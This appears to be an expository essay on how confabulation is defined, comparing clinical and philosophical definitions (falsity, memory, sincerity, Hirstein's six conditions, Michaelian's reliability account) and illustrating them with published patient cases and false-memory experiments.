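# What Counts as Confabulation: Memory Damage, Falsity, Intent to Deceive and Verbal Report

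## The traditional definition of confabulation and the dispute over it

Confabulation is a term from neurology and psychiatry for a sincere but badly founded claim. Clinicians first applied it to patients with amnesia (a severe loss of the ability to learn new information or recall past events) who answered questions about their lives by describing things that had not happened. Many writers now also use it for claims about the speaker's own body or motives, and specialists disagree over whether they should. Hirstein (2009) expects any definition to be controversial, so *Introduction*, the first chapter of a collection on the subject, begins with an example. In it, someone asks a man who retired from his office job 20 years ago what he did yesterday, and he replies that he was at the office doing the year-end inventory.

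Real patients give the same kind of answers as this hypothetical man. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes C, a 61-year-old with Korsakoff's syndrome, an amnesia caused by a lack of vitamin B1, usually after long-term alcohol misuse. C was admitted to a London hospital in the early 2000s. He said he had been working as an aircraft technician the year before, when in fact he had done that work 30 years earlier. He gave the year as 1976 and his age as 42. He also said he had not seen his brother for a long time because his brother had emigrated, but his brother visited him every week.

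Both men have forgotten a good deal, but forgetting is only part of their trouble. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker, 2017) divides memory errors into omissions, such as forgetting, where something is missing, and commissions, such as confabulation, where something is present that should not be. Some amnesic patients, when a doctor asks about yesterday, say that they cannot remember. The office worker instead fills the gap with an inventory. He is not guessing, because people generally know when they are guessing, whereas confabulators seem to believe what they say. Hirstein remarks on how serenely certain they are.

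Confabulation is harder to distinguish from delusion. Bernecker points to two differences. A delusion typically does not fit with the rest of what a person believes, and by its nature it resists counter-evidence. Neither has to be true of a confabulation. The neuropsychologist Moscovitch, in *Confabulation*, looks instead at how patients behave. A confabulating patient who hears the truth may keep to his story or drop it, and seems indifferent either way, whereas some delusional patients fiercely defend an elaborate system of beliefs. By these tests the inventory is a confabulation, because it is an everyday answer to an everyday question and belongs to no such system. But the tests do not always separate the two. Moscovitch found that confabulating patients do become stubborn once they start to act on what they have said, and according to the medical reference work StatPearls, confabulation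 and delusion may lie on a single spectrum.

### From "pseudo-reminiscences" to "Konfabulationen"

Around 1890 the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described amnesic patients who made false statements that they believed were correct. He called the phenomenon "pseudo-reminiscences". In *Confabulations (I)*, Lorente-Rovira, Berríos and colleagues (2011) trace the change of name to "confabulation" to the German-speaking doctors Karl Bonhoeffer, Carl Wernicke, Arnold Pick and Emil Kraepelin. Wernicke wrote about confabulation in 1900 and Bonhoeffer in 1901, and Pick used the word in a paper's title in 1905. "Confabulate" comes from the Latin *con* ("with") and *fabulari* ("to talk"), and at first it just meant to converse. But Hirstein supposes that the neurologists had fables in mind and thought of their patients as fable-tellers.

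This history gives less support than it seems to for restricting the word to false memories. Korsakoff's patients were amnesic, but Kraepelin, among the first to use the term, described fantastic confabulations in patients with psychosis and with paralytic dementia, a late effect of syphilis. Berríos, a historian of psychiatry, finds that the word covers two phenomena, untrue utterances by people with impaired memory and fantastic ones that psychotic patients with no memory deficit deliver with conviction.

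### What the definitions require

Berlyne (1972), in *Confabulation*, complained that psychiatrists had examined the word "delusion" more carefully than "confabulation". He defined confabulation as a falsification of memory that occurs in clear consciousness, together with an amnesia of organic origin (one caused by physical damage or disease). The psychologist George Talland, who studied Korsakoff patients in the 1960s, had defined it largely by exclusion. According to Lorente-Rovira and colleagues, his definition covers any factually incorrect statement or narrative except deliberate falsification, fantastic elaboration, random guesses, meaningless stories and the chaotic matter of delusions and hallucinations. It also excludes systematic delusions, unless they grow out of a patient's confusion about time.

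Later definitions are shorter. Berríos defines confabulations as "inaccurate or false narratives purporting to convey information about world or self". The psychologist Aikaterini Fotopoulou, whom Bernecker quotes, defines them as "false memories produced without conscious knowledge of their falsehood". Bernecker points out that the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) contains no explicit definition, only the remark that the condition often shows itself in "the recitation of imaginary events" with which a patient fills gaps in memory. In the ICD-11, the current edition of the World Health Organization's classification, a person confabulates by filling a gap in memory with a recollection that is invented, distorted or wrongly interpreted. According to the entry reproduced in Find-A-Code's *MB21.3 Confabulation* (2024), the recollection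 may concern the person's own life or the outside world, and the person must not consciously mean to deceive anyone.

| Source of the wording | False? | In words? | About memory? | Sincere? | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talland | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes: no intentional falsification | No guesses, fantasy or nonsense, and few delusions |
| Berlyne | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Clear consciousness; organic amnesia |
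| Berríos | False or inaccurate | Yes, a narrative | No: "world or self" | Not stated | Purports to inform |
| Fotopoulou | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Yes: the person does not know it is false | None |
| DSM | Imaginary events | Yes, a recitation | Yes | Not stated | Fills a gap; "often" only |
| ICD-11 | Fabricated, distorted or misinterpreted | Not stated | Yes | Yes: no conscious intention to deceive | Fills a gap |

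Falsity, or something close to it, is the only element common to every definition in the table, and some definitions elsewhere lack even that. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* starts from a definition that mentions neither "false" nor "memory" and describes confabulations as actions and verbal statements that are unintentionally incongruous with the patient's history and situation. A retired man who talks about yesterday's inventory meets every one of these definitions that doesn't also require a medical diagnosis, which may be why clinicians could ignore the differences for so long. The differences matter when the patient is not amnesic, does not speak, or happens to be right.

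Bernecker also notes that the definitions he collects all define confabulation in terms of belief, truth, evidence or intention, and that none mentions the mechanism that produces it. He thinks this is because many different neurological conditions can cause confabulation, and because it also occurs in people with no known deficit. Berlyne's definition comes closest to naming a cause by requiring organic amnesia, but this excludes every healthy person.

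### Three criteria, and a clause about deceit

Hirstein reduces the traditional definition to three criteria: confabulations are (1) false (2) reports (3) about memories. The office worker's claim that he was at the office yesterday meets all three. It is false, he states it in words, and he presents it as something he remembers.

The first and third criteria need some care even in this simple case. His claim is false, but not necessarily in every part, since he presumably did do inventories when he had the job. The neuropsychologist Gianfranco Dalla Barba allows for this in a definition, quoted by Bernecker, that covers both episodes that never happened and real ones that the patient puts in the wrong time or place. The criterion "about memories" might mean that the patient offers the claim as a memory, or that the claim derives from one. Hirstein maintains that many confabulations, even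 in Korsakoff's syndrome, are invented on the spot with no actual memory behind them. Moscovitch holds that patients most often draw on their own experiences and thoughts, including very recent ones. One of his patients took him for an insurance salesman because the two had just been discussing a friend who was one. If Hirstein is right about even some of the Korsakoff cases, the criterion can only mean that the patient offers the claim as a memory. Otherwise it would exclude some of the patients for whom doctors adopted the word.

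The question of deceit is separate. The three criteria concern the claim, and an informant with access to the patient's family and records could check each of them. Whether the patient means to mislead is a fact about the patient's state of mind. Modern definitions commonly require the *absence* of an intent to deceive, so that if a patient were found out in a deliberate lie, the lie would not be a confabulation, however false it was and however bad the patient's memory. Moscovitch's phrase for this is "honest lying". Hirstein reports a consensus among researchers that confabulating patients are not lying on purpose, though they often have an obvious motive to, namely to seem healthy. (An older theory, that patients invent things to spare themselves embarrassment, sits uneasily with the clause.)

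The ICD-11 version of the clause rules out an intention to deceive, whereas Fotopoulou's rules out knowledge that the memory is false. A man who tells a tall story at dinner, to an audience that knows it is one, does not intend to deceive anyone but knows the story is untrue. Fotopoulou's version excludes him, but a definition that requires only a false claim made without deceptive intent does not. Hirstein observes that anyone defending such a definition must then list exceptions for jokes, irony and fiction.

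### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation, and Schnider's four forms

Clinicians also divide confabulations into provoked ones, which are given in answer to a question or a memory test, and spontaneous ones, which occur without an outside prompt. Lorente-Rovira and colleagues take this division from Kopelman's earlier work and regard it as probably the most widely accepted. According to Kopelman, provoked confabulations are common among amnesic patients and resemble healthy people's memory errors after a long interval, so they may be a normal response to a weak memory. He considers spontaneous ones uncommon and connects them with amnesia combined with frontal lobe disturbance.

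Moscovitch prints an interview that shows how one provoked confabulation can lead to another. HW was 61 and had widespread frontal damage after an operation for a brain haemorrhage. He told the interviewer that he had been married for about four months, though he had been married for over 30 years. He then said that he had four children, laughed, and remarked that this was not bad for four months. When asked how he had managed it, he said the children were adopted. Moscovitch calls the four months a *primary* confabulation, because it was HW's honest answer to a question, and the adoption a *secondary* one, because it was probably an attempt to reconcile that answer with his knowledge that he had four grown children.

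The neurologist Armin Schnider thinks two categories are too few and proposes four. He and his co-workers tested the scheme on 29 amnesic patients in *Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012), the source of most of the examples here.

*Intrusions* are the least dramatic form of confabulation. A patient trying to recall a list of words produces some that were never on it. Healthy people do this too, about once per test on average.

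*Momentary confabulations* are false recollections that a person voices in reply to a question or in another situation that invites a comment. Doctors report this form most often. HW's four-month marriage and the office worker's inventory are both examples.

*Fantastic confabulations* have no basis in reality and make little sense. A 34-year-old man with brain damage after a cardiac arrest talked for weeks about his missions as a spy. He claimed that a helicopter had landed in his garden the day before and that armed soldiers had tried to kill him.

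*Behaviourally spontaneous confabulation* is a syndrome in which patients have amnesia, are disoriented, and act on their confabulations. Ten of the 29 patients had it. Five of the ten repeatedly tried to leave the unit to go to work. Another repeatedly prepared for dinner guests who were not coming, and one man believed he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, both of whom visited him regularly. The name is a little misleading, because "spontaneous" refers to patients acting on their false ideas, and the same patients also confabulate when questioned.

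Intrusions did not reliably accompany the other forms of confabulation in this group. One man produced 20 intrusions on the word list but was well oriented and did not have the behavioural syndrome, while another produced none and did have it. This is some evidence that "confabulation" covers more than one disorder, even when every patient is amnesic and every error is an error of memory. However, it comes from 29 people, only one of whom had the fantastic form, and Lorente-Rovira and colleagues had earlier questioned whether the four subtypes were valid. They also note that researchers have not settled whether spontaneous confabulation is a severe degree of provoked confabulation or a different phenomenon.

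### The two schools

During the 20th century doctors extended the word "confabulation" to patients with no obvious memory disorder. Hirstein partly credits the neurologist Norman Geschwind, who in 1965 described "confabulatory responses" in two cases unrelated to memory. One patient reported on his visual field when there was nothing in it to see, and another misnamed objects in his hand. Other authors then used the word for patients who deny that they are paralysed or blind, patients who believe that an impostor has replaced a relative, and split-brain patients, whose surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain.

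Hirstein describes two schools that have come out of this dispute. One uses the word narrowly, for false memory reports only. The definitions from Berlyne, Dalla Barba, Fotopoulou, the ICD-11 and StatPearls belong to this school. The other school, which Hirstein says is growing, uses the word broadly, to cover perception, the body, actions and reasons as well. Hirstein is its most systematic advocate, and his six-condition definition requires neither falsity nor a link to memory. Berríos's "world or self" definition is also broad, as is Max Coltheart and Martha Turner's proposal that to confabulate is to give an answer to an unanswerable question.

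Researchers do not fit neatly into these schools. Moscovitch studies memory patients, but he accepts that patients who deny their paralysis or blindness also confabulate, and that their confabulations have the same characteristics. Bernecker limits his theory to mnemonic confabulation, where the person seems to remember something, and says that other kinds exist. Berríos wrote one of the broad definitions, but he also co-wrote the review with Lorente-Rovira, which is limited to memory. *Stranger than Fiction* treats clinical confabulation as a symptom of disorders with memory impairment, and non-clinical confabulation as much more widespread. It says that researchers define the non-clinical kind by the epistemic faults of the claim, but disagree about which faults those are. Hirstein concludes that there is "no orthodox, problem-free definition", and nothing in the later literature overturns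 that conclusion.

Hirstein objects that a memory criterion excludes split-brain and paralysed patients by definition, before anyone has looked at what they have in common with amnesic patients. On the other side, *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, a clinical trial report, notes that memory confabulations and misidentifications of people or places often occur in the same patient but can also occur separately, which suggests different mechanisms. Schnider similarly distinguishes healthy people's false memories from patients' confabulations. He thinks the false memories arise mainly when the brain first stores an event, and the confabulations when a patient tries to retrieve one. Hirstein, however, concludes from research on healthy people that they confabulate too, so nobody should reserve the word for patients.

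### How a case can test a definition

The dispute is partly about how to use a word, and no observation can refute a decision about usage. But a medical definition is supposed to group together things that belong together, and a well-chosen case can show that it doesn't. Bernecker considers the objection that philosophers should wait to define confabulation until medicine has identified the phenomenon, and replies that he is offering friendly help.

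The method is to vary one criterion and hold everything else fixed. Suppose the retired office worker says nothing about yesterday, but next morning puts on his tie and sets off for the office. His amnesia, his mistaken picture of his life and his confidence in it are unchanged, but he makes no report. If confabulations must be reports, he is no longer confabulating, and anyone who defends that criterion needs a reason, other than his silence, to treat the two cases as different in kind. Without one, the criterion only reflects a feature of the first cases that doctors happened to write up.

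A defender of a criterion may well have a reason to distinguish cases that are otherwise the same. "Otherwise the same" can mean that two patients behave alike, equally assured and equally unconcerned when corrected, or that the same brain failure causes their behaviour. Cases that match in behaviour may differ in cause, as the evidence on misidentification suggests. A case is therefore the strongest evidence against a criterion when both behaviour and cause match. Such a match is easiest to find within a single patient with the same damage, as with the office worker and his tie.

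Definitions can also be too broad. If a confabulation were any false claim made without intent to deceive, then a traveller who misreads the timetable and tells a friend the wrong platform would be confabulating, as would anyone else who passes on an honest mistake.

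## Is it lying? Embarrassed patients, pathological liars and forced inventions

People sometimes take confabulating patients for liars when the patients are only mistaken. *Confabulation: A Bridge Between Neurology and Psychiatry?* (*Psychiatric Times*, 2009) describes Mr A, a 73-year-old nursing home resident who had been a successful and well-liked businessman until a stroke two years earlier damaged his memory. He made claims about the aides, such as that they were sleeping with him, but there was no evidence for any of his stories. The aides thought he was trying to get them into trouble and called him "a liar and a troublemaker". The article presents his stories as confabulations that the staff mistook for malice.

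### The theory that patients are covering up

Doctors have held a milder version of the aides' suspicion for over a century. In 1901 Bonhoeffer described a "confabulation of embarrassment", in which a patient who cannot remember something makes up an answer to hide the gap. He distinguished it from spontaneous confabulation, which is often fantastic and goes well beyond what is needed to hide a gap. Berríos writes that the "received view" is that confabulating patients are intent on covering up a memory deficit, and he finds that this idea persists in various disguised forms. *Psychiatric Times* cites a 1986 paper by R. Joseph for the blunter view that confabulation is an extreme form of lying or deception.

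However, "covering up" can mean two things. A patient is lying if he knows he has no memory of yesterday but invents a trip to the shops and hopes the doctor believes it. Alternatively, he might find not knowing so unpleasant that a trip to the shops comes to mind and he mistakes it for a memory. This is a motivated error, because he has a motive for the claim but doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Hirstein separates intent from motive in a list of seven questions about confabulation, which Lorente-Rovira and colleagues reproduce. The first question is whether the patient tries to deceive, the second is whether he has a motive, and the fifth is whether the confabulation fills a gap.

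Berríos thinks the covering-up theory faces a dilemma. If patients are fully aware of their purpose, it is hard to tell confabulation from lying. If they are not aware of it at all, "purpose" no longer means very much, and confabulation becomes hard to tell from delusion. The first objection seems right. The second is less damaging, since wishful thinking is familiar and nobody has to plan it. But a patient cannot confirm an unconscious motive, so the evidence for it has to come from what he says and when he says it.

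A lecture in the University of Cape Town's *What is a Mind* course offers evidence of this kind. The lecturer had treated an electronic engineer who bled into his frontal lobes during an operation on a brain tumour. They met six days a week in the same London office, and every day the engineer introduced himself as if for the first time, often taking the lecturer for a client. At the ninth session he touched the scar on his head and said "hi, doc". When the lecturer asked about the scar, he replied that a "C-49 cartridge", which he called a memory module, was missing, and suggested ordering a new one. Then he said that he got on quite happily without it. Next he said that an operation had already fixed the problem, mixing up his brain surgery with a pacemaker and some dental implants. Finally he said that he had taken a knock in a rugby match and a famous sports doctor had told him to play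 on.

Each of these stories admits that something has happened to the engineer but makes it less frightening. The lecturer concludes that confabulation is self-deception, and differs from lying because a lie does not reassure the person who tells it. This fits the engineer well, but it is easy to read comfort into a story after the fact. It is harder to see how the other patient was comforted by believing that he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter.

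Moscovitch doubts that motives explain much. He argues that most confabulating patients with brain injuries are so apathetic about their condition that it is difficult to see them as defending themselves against anxiety. He makes an exception for some patients with dementia. Guido Gainotti found in 1975 that patients with dementia who had always tended to deny or explain away illness, and who needed prestige and dominance, were two or three times more likely to confabulate than those without these traits. Moscovitch also points out that the covering-up theory might explain why his patient HW said that his four grown children were adopted, but not his earlier claim that he had been married for only four months, which created the inconsistency in the first place.

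Specialists still disagree about whether patients confabulate to compensate for gaps in their memory. Lorente-Rovira and colleagues quote a working definition from Asaf Gilboa and Moscovitch that calls confabulations unintentional and probably not compensatory. StatPearls (2024) also says that patients confabulate "without the intention of deceit", but it includes the hypothesis that they are compensating. Comparing amnesic patients who confabulate with those who don't tests that hypothesis more directly. A definition of confabulation can leave the question open, because both sides agree that the patient is not trying to fool anyone.

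### The evidence that patients mean what they say

If confabulating patients were lying, the obvious motive would be to appear healthy, but many of their claims are badly suited to that. HW's interviewer told him that according to his record he had been married for over 30 years, and asked whether that sounded more reasonable. A man trying to appear healthy would have agreed. HW said no. He found the idea of 30 years with the same woman "very strange", and added a previous wife and a divorce. When the interviewer established that he was a Catholic and suggested that this would make a divorce difficult, HW said the first marriage had been invalid. He could see that there was a problem with each answer, but he did not revise his claim that he had been married for four months.

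A liar also needs a listener who might believe the lie. The Cape Town lecturer remarks that the engineer's stories would have been "ridiculous lies", because his listener was sitting in the room with him and knew why they were there. *Psychiatric Times* retells a similar case from Schnider's group. A 62-year-old woman who had had a stroke told one of her examiners, Dr S, that the two of them had done physiotherapy that morning and that he had then shown her a camel made of dots on a computer. She had done physiotherapy with someone else, and the dotted animals came from a test two weeks before, so Dr S would have known that her story was false.

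This argument assumes that the patient can keep track of what the listener knows, but someone with a bad enough memory might lie and do it badly. Patients' behaviour is better evidence. Schnider told the magazine Brain & Life that patients perceive themselves in another time, place and situation, and act accordingly. One woman wanted to feed her little boy, although all her children were adults. When a patient repeatedly tries to leave the hospital for work, the simplest explanation is that he believes he is expected there, not that he is trying to hide his memory loss from an examiner.

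But only some patients act on what they say. Suppose an amnesic woman, asked what she did yesterday, says she went to the shops, and the doctor moves on. She has not defended the story or acted on it, and it did her no harm. If the doctor had challenged her, she might have dropped it at once, as some of Moscovitch's patients did "in deference to the examiner". An embarrassed person whose bluff had failed would do the same. Her indifference would not show whether she was lying, since people do not usually care much about small lies either.

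She might also have been guessing. Berríos notes that confabulations, particularly provoked ones, occur in conversation, and that the way a question is asked may make them more likely. A doctor waiting for an answer puts some pressure on the patient. Doctors report brief answers of this kind most often, but the best evidence of sincerity comes from patients who do much more than answer questions. The consensus that confabulators are not deliberately lying rests on strong evidence in the dramatic cases. Applying it to the woman and her shopping is a reasonable extrapolation from other patients, though nothing she has said or done confirms it.

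### Pathological liars

People with pseudologia fantastica, or pathological lying, tell stories that can sound just like confabulations. The stories are elaborate and exaggerated accounts of themselves, often told for years without any clear external gain. *Pseudologia fantastica* (Kainth, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 cases from 34 articles. About two thirds of the patients had lied about their health or drug use, and 24 about their education, work or achievements. The most common motives were self-aggrandisement (21 cases) and attention (20), although the reviewers inferred the motive when a case report did not give one.

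They also recorded how patients reacted when first confronted. Twenty admitted to lying or accepted that they had. Fifteen changed the lie or referred the questioner to somebody else, 13 became angry or argumentative, and 7 denied that it was a lie. Some patients reacted in more than one way. Another 11 had not been confronted or had no reaction described in the reports, so the 20 who admitted lying were a little under half of the remaining 44.

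An admission is evidence that the patient had access to the truth all along. HW had no such access, so confronting him could not have produced a confession. A patient who says "yes, I made it up" is confessing, but one who says "well, if you say so" is only deferring, which confabulating patients also do. Kainth and colleagues put "reluctant agreement" in the same category as self-confession, so some of the 20 may have conceded less than the total suggests.

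Kainth and colleagues separate the two conditions differently, by how reproducible and durable the stories are. This test is doubtful because one of Schnider's patients talked about his missions as a spy for weeks. Checking whether the speaker knows the story is false seems more promising, even if it is harder to do. The review by Kainth and colleagues provides little evidence about people who might have both conditions, because it excluded studies of patients with neurological illness.

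Pathological lying also shows why intention and motive need to be treated separately. According to the reviewers, pathological liars make things up intentionally but are not conscious of why they do it. If the Cape Town lecturer is right, the engineer also had an unconscious motive, but he did not intend to make anything up.

### People who have to invent an answer

Psychologists can get healthy people to make false claims and later test what they remember. According to Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2020), in *Adopting a fictitious autobiography*, the method goes back to a 1998 experiment by Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza. Participants watched a nine-minute film clip and then answered questions about it, including some about things that were not in the clip. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*, a review of research on deception and suggestion, gives the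 example of being asked what someone stole when nobody had stolen anything. One group had to answer every question, guessing if they did not know. The control group answered only when they were certain. A week later, the experimenters asked everyone to tell the truth about what they had seen, and people in the first group remembered seeing details that they had made up.

Quin Chrobak and Zaragoza went further in 2008. They made participants invent whole events, with people, places and actions that had never appeared on the screen. Eight weeks later, participants falsely remembered events they had invented.

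Researchers call this method "forced confabulation", but for the first session the name is misleading. A participant who invents a theft on the experimenter's orders knows that she is inventing it. She is not lying either, because the experimenter told her to do it and is not deceived. If she sincerely describes the same theft eight weeks later, she has a much better claim to be confabulating. The speaker and the story are the same on both occasions, and what has changed is that she now believes it. (Schnider would still keep her apart from his patients, since he thinks healthy people's false memories arise differently.)

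Lies may sometimes turn into beliefs in the same way, but they can also weaken belief. Danielle Polage had participants try to convince other people that they had experienced certain childhood events when they had not. A week later, most participants believed in the events less than before, and only 10 to 16 per cent believed in them more. Polage suggests that lying takes effort, and that remembering this effort reminds people where the story came from.

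Riesthuis and colleagues tested a much more intensive form of pretending. They asked some participants to become "Robin Miller", a 23-year-old business student who dreamed of owning a bakery in Paris. These participants practised method acting every day for a week, kept a journal about it, and later had to convince an interviewer that they were Robin. The researchers measured how strongly participants believed that, as children, they had got stuck in a tree, baked their own birthday cake, and helped to make cupcakes for a school sale. They predicted that belief would rise, but in the 79 people they analysed it had not changed after the pretence ended, and a follow-up about a year later found no change either. The researchers had calculated that they needed 86 people to detect a medium-sized effect, so the study could easily have missed a small one.

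These experiments give only limited support to the idea that liars come to believe their own lies. Inventing an answer under pressure seems to create false memories, but deliberate deception mostly does not, at least over a week. The comparison is rough, because Ackil and Zaragoza tested memory for a film while Polage, like Riesthuis and colleagues, asked about childhood. If the difference holds, an examiner who presses an amnesic patient for an answer has more reason to worry about turning a guess into a memory than about encouraging the patient to lie.

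### "Honest lying"

Moscovitch's phrase "honest lying" is literally a contradiction, since a person who believes what he says is not lying. But it describes the listener's position rather well. Mr A's aides heard the kind of thing that liars say, from a man who probably believed it. Moscovitch explains that the patient typically has no intent to deceive and is unaware that what he says is false.

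Hirstein considers a definition based on the first condition alone, in which to confabulate is to make a false claim without intending to deceive. He had once used roughly this definition himself, in *Self-Deception and Confabulation*, which describes confabulation as an ongoing tendency to make false utterances without intent to deceive. He later objected that the definition also covers jokes, stories and honest mistakes. The participants who invented thefts on request are another counterexample, and perhaps a better one than the jokers, because they were answering a serious question about what they had seen. Their answers were false and not meant to deceive, but they were not yet confabulating.

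Requiring the speaker to believe the claim, as Hirstein's own definition does, would exclude most of these cases. Jokers and storytellers do not believe what they say, and neither did the participants in their first session. But the traveller with the wrong platform number does believe what he says. Requiring an "ongoing tendency" would exclude him if he erred only once, but not if he consulted an out-of-date timetable every morning.

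Something other than sincerity must therefore separate the traveller from HW. The traveller had a reason for his belief, although the timetable he relied on was wrong. HW had just told his interviewer about four grown children, but did not realise that the four months must be wrong. Hirstein argues that a confabulator's claim is ill-grounded, meaning that it lacks adequate evidence or comes from an unreliable process, and that the confabulator should know this but does not.

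An intent to deceive, then, rules out confabulation. If the aides had found a notebook in which Mr A planned his stories, they would have been right that he was lying. Finding no notebook would not have proved that he was confabulating, because he might have misunderstood something he saw.

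## The amnesic patient who names the right day

An examiner asks a man with Korsakoff's syndrome what day of the week it is. The man has answered this question wrong four times before, but this time he correctly says "Tuesday". Hirstein uses this case against the traditional definition, which requires a confabulation to be false and so excludes this answer. He thinks we may still want to call it a confabulation, because of the four earlier mistakes and because we have good reason to believe the man confabulates in general.

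Suppose the man has no idea what day it is. A weekday comes to mind, with all seven equally likely, and he believes it. Each answer then has a one in seven chance of being right. The chance that five answers in a row are all wrong is (6/7)⁵, or about 46%, so he has about a 54% chance of getting at least one right by luck alone. If he gets one right, a falsity criterion would count only the other four as confabulations, although the same process produced all five.

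The problem is even clearer if the man always says "Tuesday". An examiner who asks him once a day, starting on a Friday, will record four errors and then a correct answer, even though the man has done the same thing on all five days.

Bernecker quotes a similar example from Ryan McKay and Marcel Kinsbourne, who imagine a patient with no access to the facts of his own life who happens to give the right answer when asked his age. Bernecker adds a hypochondriac who seems to remember having had thyroid cancer. He has little or no evidence for this, but he did have the cancer, and nobody detected it. Philosophers call a confabulation that happens to be true a *veridical confabulation*. The term sounds contradictory, but Kourken Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, defends it by comparison with a hallucination that happens to match the scene in front of the person's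 eyes. A feverish man who hallucinates a cat at the foot of his bed is still hallucinating if a real cat happens to be there.

How often this happens depends on the question. The philosopher Sarah Robins accepts that veridical confabulations are possible but thinks there may never have been one. That is believable for a detailed memory of an event. If a story has five independent details, each of which could have gone seven ways, a patient who invents it at random will get the whole story right once in 16,807 attempts. For one-word answers it is much harder to believe. A nurse who asks 12 disoriented patients the day every morning will hear about 12 lucky answers a week, if they answer at random. (Language models can also reach true answers by chance.)

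### Luck or knowledge

Hirstein assumes in this case that the fifth answer came about in the same way as the other four. But the man may have seen the date on a newspaper a minute earlier. He would then have known that it was Tuesday, and his answer would not be confabulation, despite his record of errors.

Suppose the patient learns the real day on one occasion in eight and confabulates on the other seven. One in seven of those confabulations will be right by luck, which is also one occasion in eight. Half of his correct answers express knowledge and half are lucky, and nobody can tell which are which by checking a calendar. The lucky answers are enough to support the argument against the falsity criterion. But a definition that replaces falsity should also distinguish them from the answers that express knowledge, and "he usually gets it wrong" does not.

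### Ordinary stories and misplaced memories

Many confabulations are partly true. The patient who wanted to feed her little boy did have children, though they had all grown up. Even an absurd story can have true parts. Michaelian retells the case of SD, a man with a severe head injury who said that he had won a running race the day before and that his prize was a piece of meat, which ended up on his right knee. SD had been a runner and had once injured his right knee in a race.

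Most confabulations are much less odd than SD's. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, report that less than 5% of confabulations in the studies they draw on were bizarre or fantastic. The great majority were plausible, and typically the patient mistook a habit or a repeated event for a single event from a particular time.

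One of their patients, MG, told the radiologist why he was waiting for a brain scan. He said he had come to the hospital that day with a friend who needed admission to the neurology department, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had neurological problems too and had sent him for a scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist did not suspect that anything was wrong with the story.

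Dalla Barba and La Corte also compare two patients' answers to a doctor who asked how their illness had begun. CA, a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, described a sore throat so bad that she could not go to school, and said that her mother had called the doctor. CD, a 33-year-old woman, accurately described the onset of her meningitis, when she woke with a strong headache, vomited, and could not keep her eyes open. Neither answer sounds wrong to someone who doesn't know the patient's age and diagnosis.

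MG's and CA's stories were both false, so neither is a counterexample to the falsity criterion. They do make it harder to apply, because a listener has to know the facts to tell that such a story is false. They also suggest that accidental truth may be common. A patient who has toast every morning but remembers no particular breakfast might, when asked about this morning, confidently describe eating toast as though he remembered it. He would be mistaking a habit for an event, just as Dalla Barba's patients do, but he would be right almost every day. The retired office worker could have answered "at the office" in the same way when he still worked there, and on most days nobody would have noticed anything wrong.

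The man with the toast is a harder case than the man with the weekday, because his success is not a rare fluke. Whether he counts as confabulating depends on which criterion replaces falsity.

### Hirstein's six conditions

Hirstein's replacement for falsity is that the claim is ill-grounded. He states his definition for a speaker called Jan and a claim *p*. She confabulates if and only if she meets all of these conditions:

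1. She claims that *p*.
2. She believes it.
3. Her thought that *p* is ill-grounded.
4. She does not know that it is ill-grounded.
5. She should know this.
6. She is confident that *p*.

The second condition requires sincerity, and the sixth requires the serene certainty that Hirstein finds striking. The third concerns whatever went wrong when the thought arose, and the fourth concerns the failure to catch it. In the fifth, Hirstein uses "should" to mean that Jan would not make the claim if her brain were working properly, particularly the executive processes that check memories and perceptions. He does not mean that she has a moral duty.

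The man who says "Tuesday" by luck meets all six of Hirstein's conditions, provided he is confident. He sincerely claims that it is Tuesday, he has nothing to go on, and he does not realise this, whereas a healthy man would say that he had lost track or look for a calendar. He is confabulating even though he is right, because none of the conditions concerns truth. If he has just read the date on a newspaper, he is not confabulating, because his thought is well-grounded. Hirstein's definition therefore separates lucky answers from informed ones, which a falsity criterion could not do because both are true.

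Whether the patient's claim about the toast meets the definition is less clear, because that depends on what "ill-grounded" means. According to Bernecker, Hirstein follows the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who holds that a belief is justified only if a reliable process produced it and the person had no other reliable process available that would have led him to reject it. The patient's belief that he ate toast seems to meet both conditions. His usual breakfast is a good guide to today's, and the crumbs on his plate would have confirmed the belief if he had looked at them. His further belief that he remembers eating the toast is ill-grounded. So on Hirstein's definition he may be confabulating about his memory but not about his breakfast.

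Bernecker thinks two of the other conditions need revising. Jan might suspect that her thought is ill-grounded without having good enough reasons to *know* that it is. She would then still meet the fourth condition, so he would require that she not even *believe* her thought is ill-grounded. He also considers the fifth condition too strict, because healthy people who misreport the reasons for their choices may have had no way of knowing better.

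Bernecker (2025) raises another difficulty for the fifth condition. He argues in *Remembering Memory* that nobody can tell by reflection alone whether a mental image comes from memory or imagination. Feelings of familiarity, for instance, accompany some fantasies and are missing from some memories. If he is right, "should know" has to mean that a patient ought to check a confabulation against other things he knows, since he could not spot it by inspection alone. HW could have checked his four months of marriage against his four grown children.

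### Michaelian's unreliable memory

Michaelian also defines confabulation by how a claim arises, but his definition doesn't depend on what the patient should know. He holds that a person confabulates when their memory system works unreliably. A reliable system, in his sense, *tends* to produce mostly accurate representations, at least under normal conditions, though it can still have a poor record through bad luck.

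His account is part of the simulation theory of memory, which holds that remembering an event means imagining it reliably from whatever information is available. That information often includes traces of the event itself, but it need not. All remembering therefore involves some invention, and confabulating means inventing in a way that is unlikely to match the past. SD combined a race, a knee and a piece of meat, which is an unreliable way to work out what happened the day before. The process can be reliable or unreliable and its result accurate or inaccurate, which gives four outcomes.

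| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable process** | Remembering | Misremembering |
| **Unreliable process** | Veridical confabulation | Falsidical confabulation |

Misremembering is the everyday kind of error. Healthy people who study a list of related words, such as "hospital", "sick" and "nurse", often recall a word like "doctor" that was not on it. They usually also recall many of the real words, and Michaelian takes the mistake to be a by-product of a memory that works properly.

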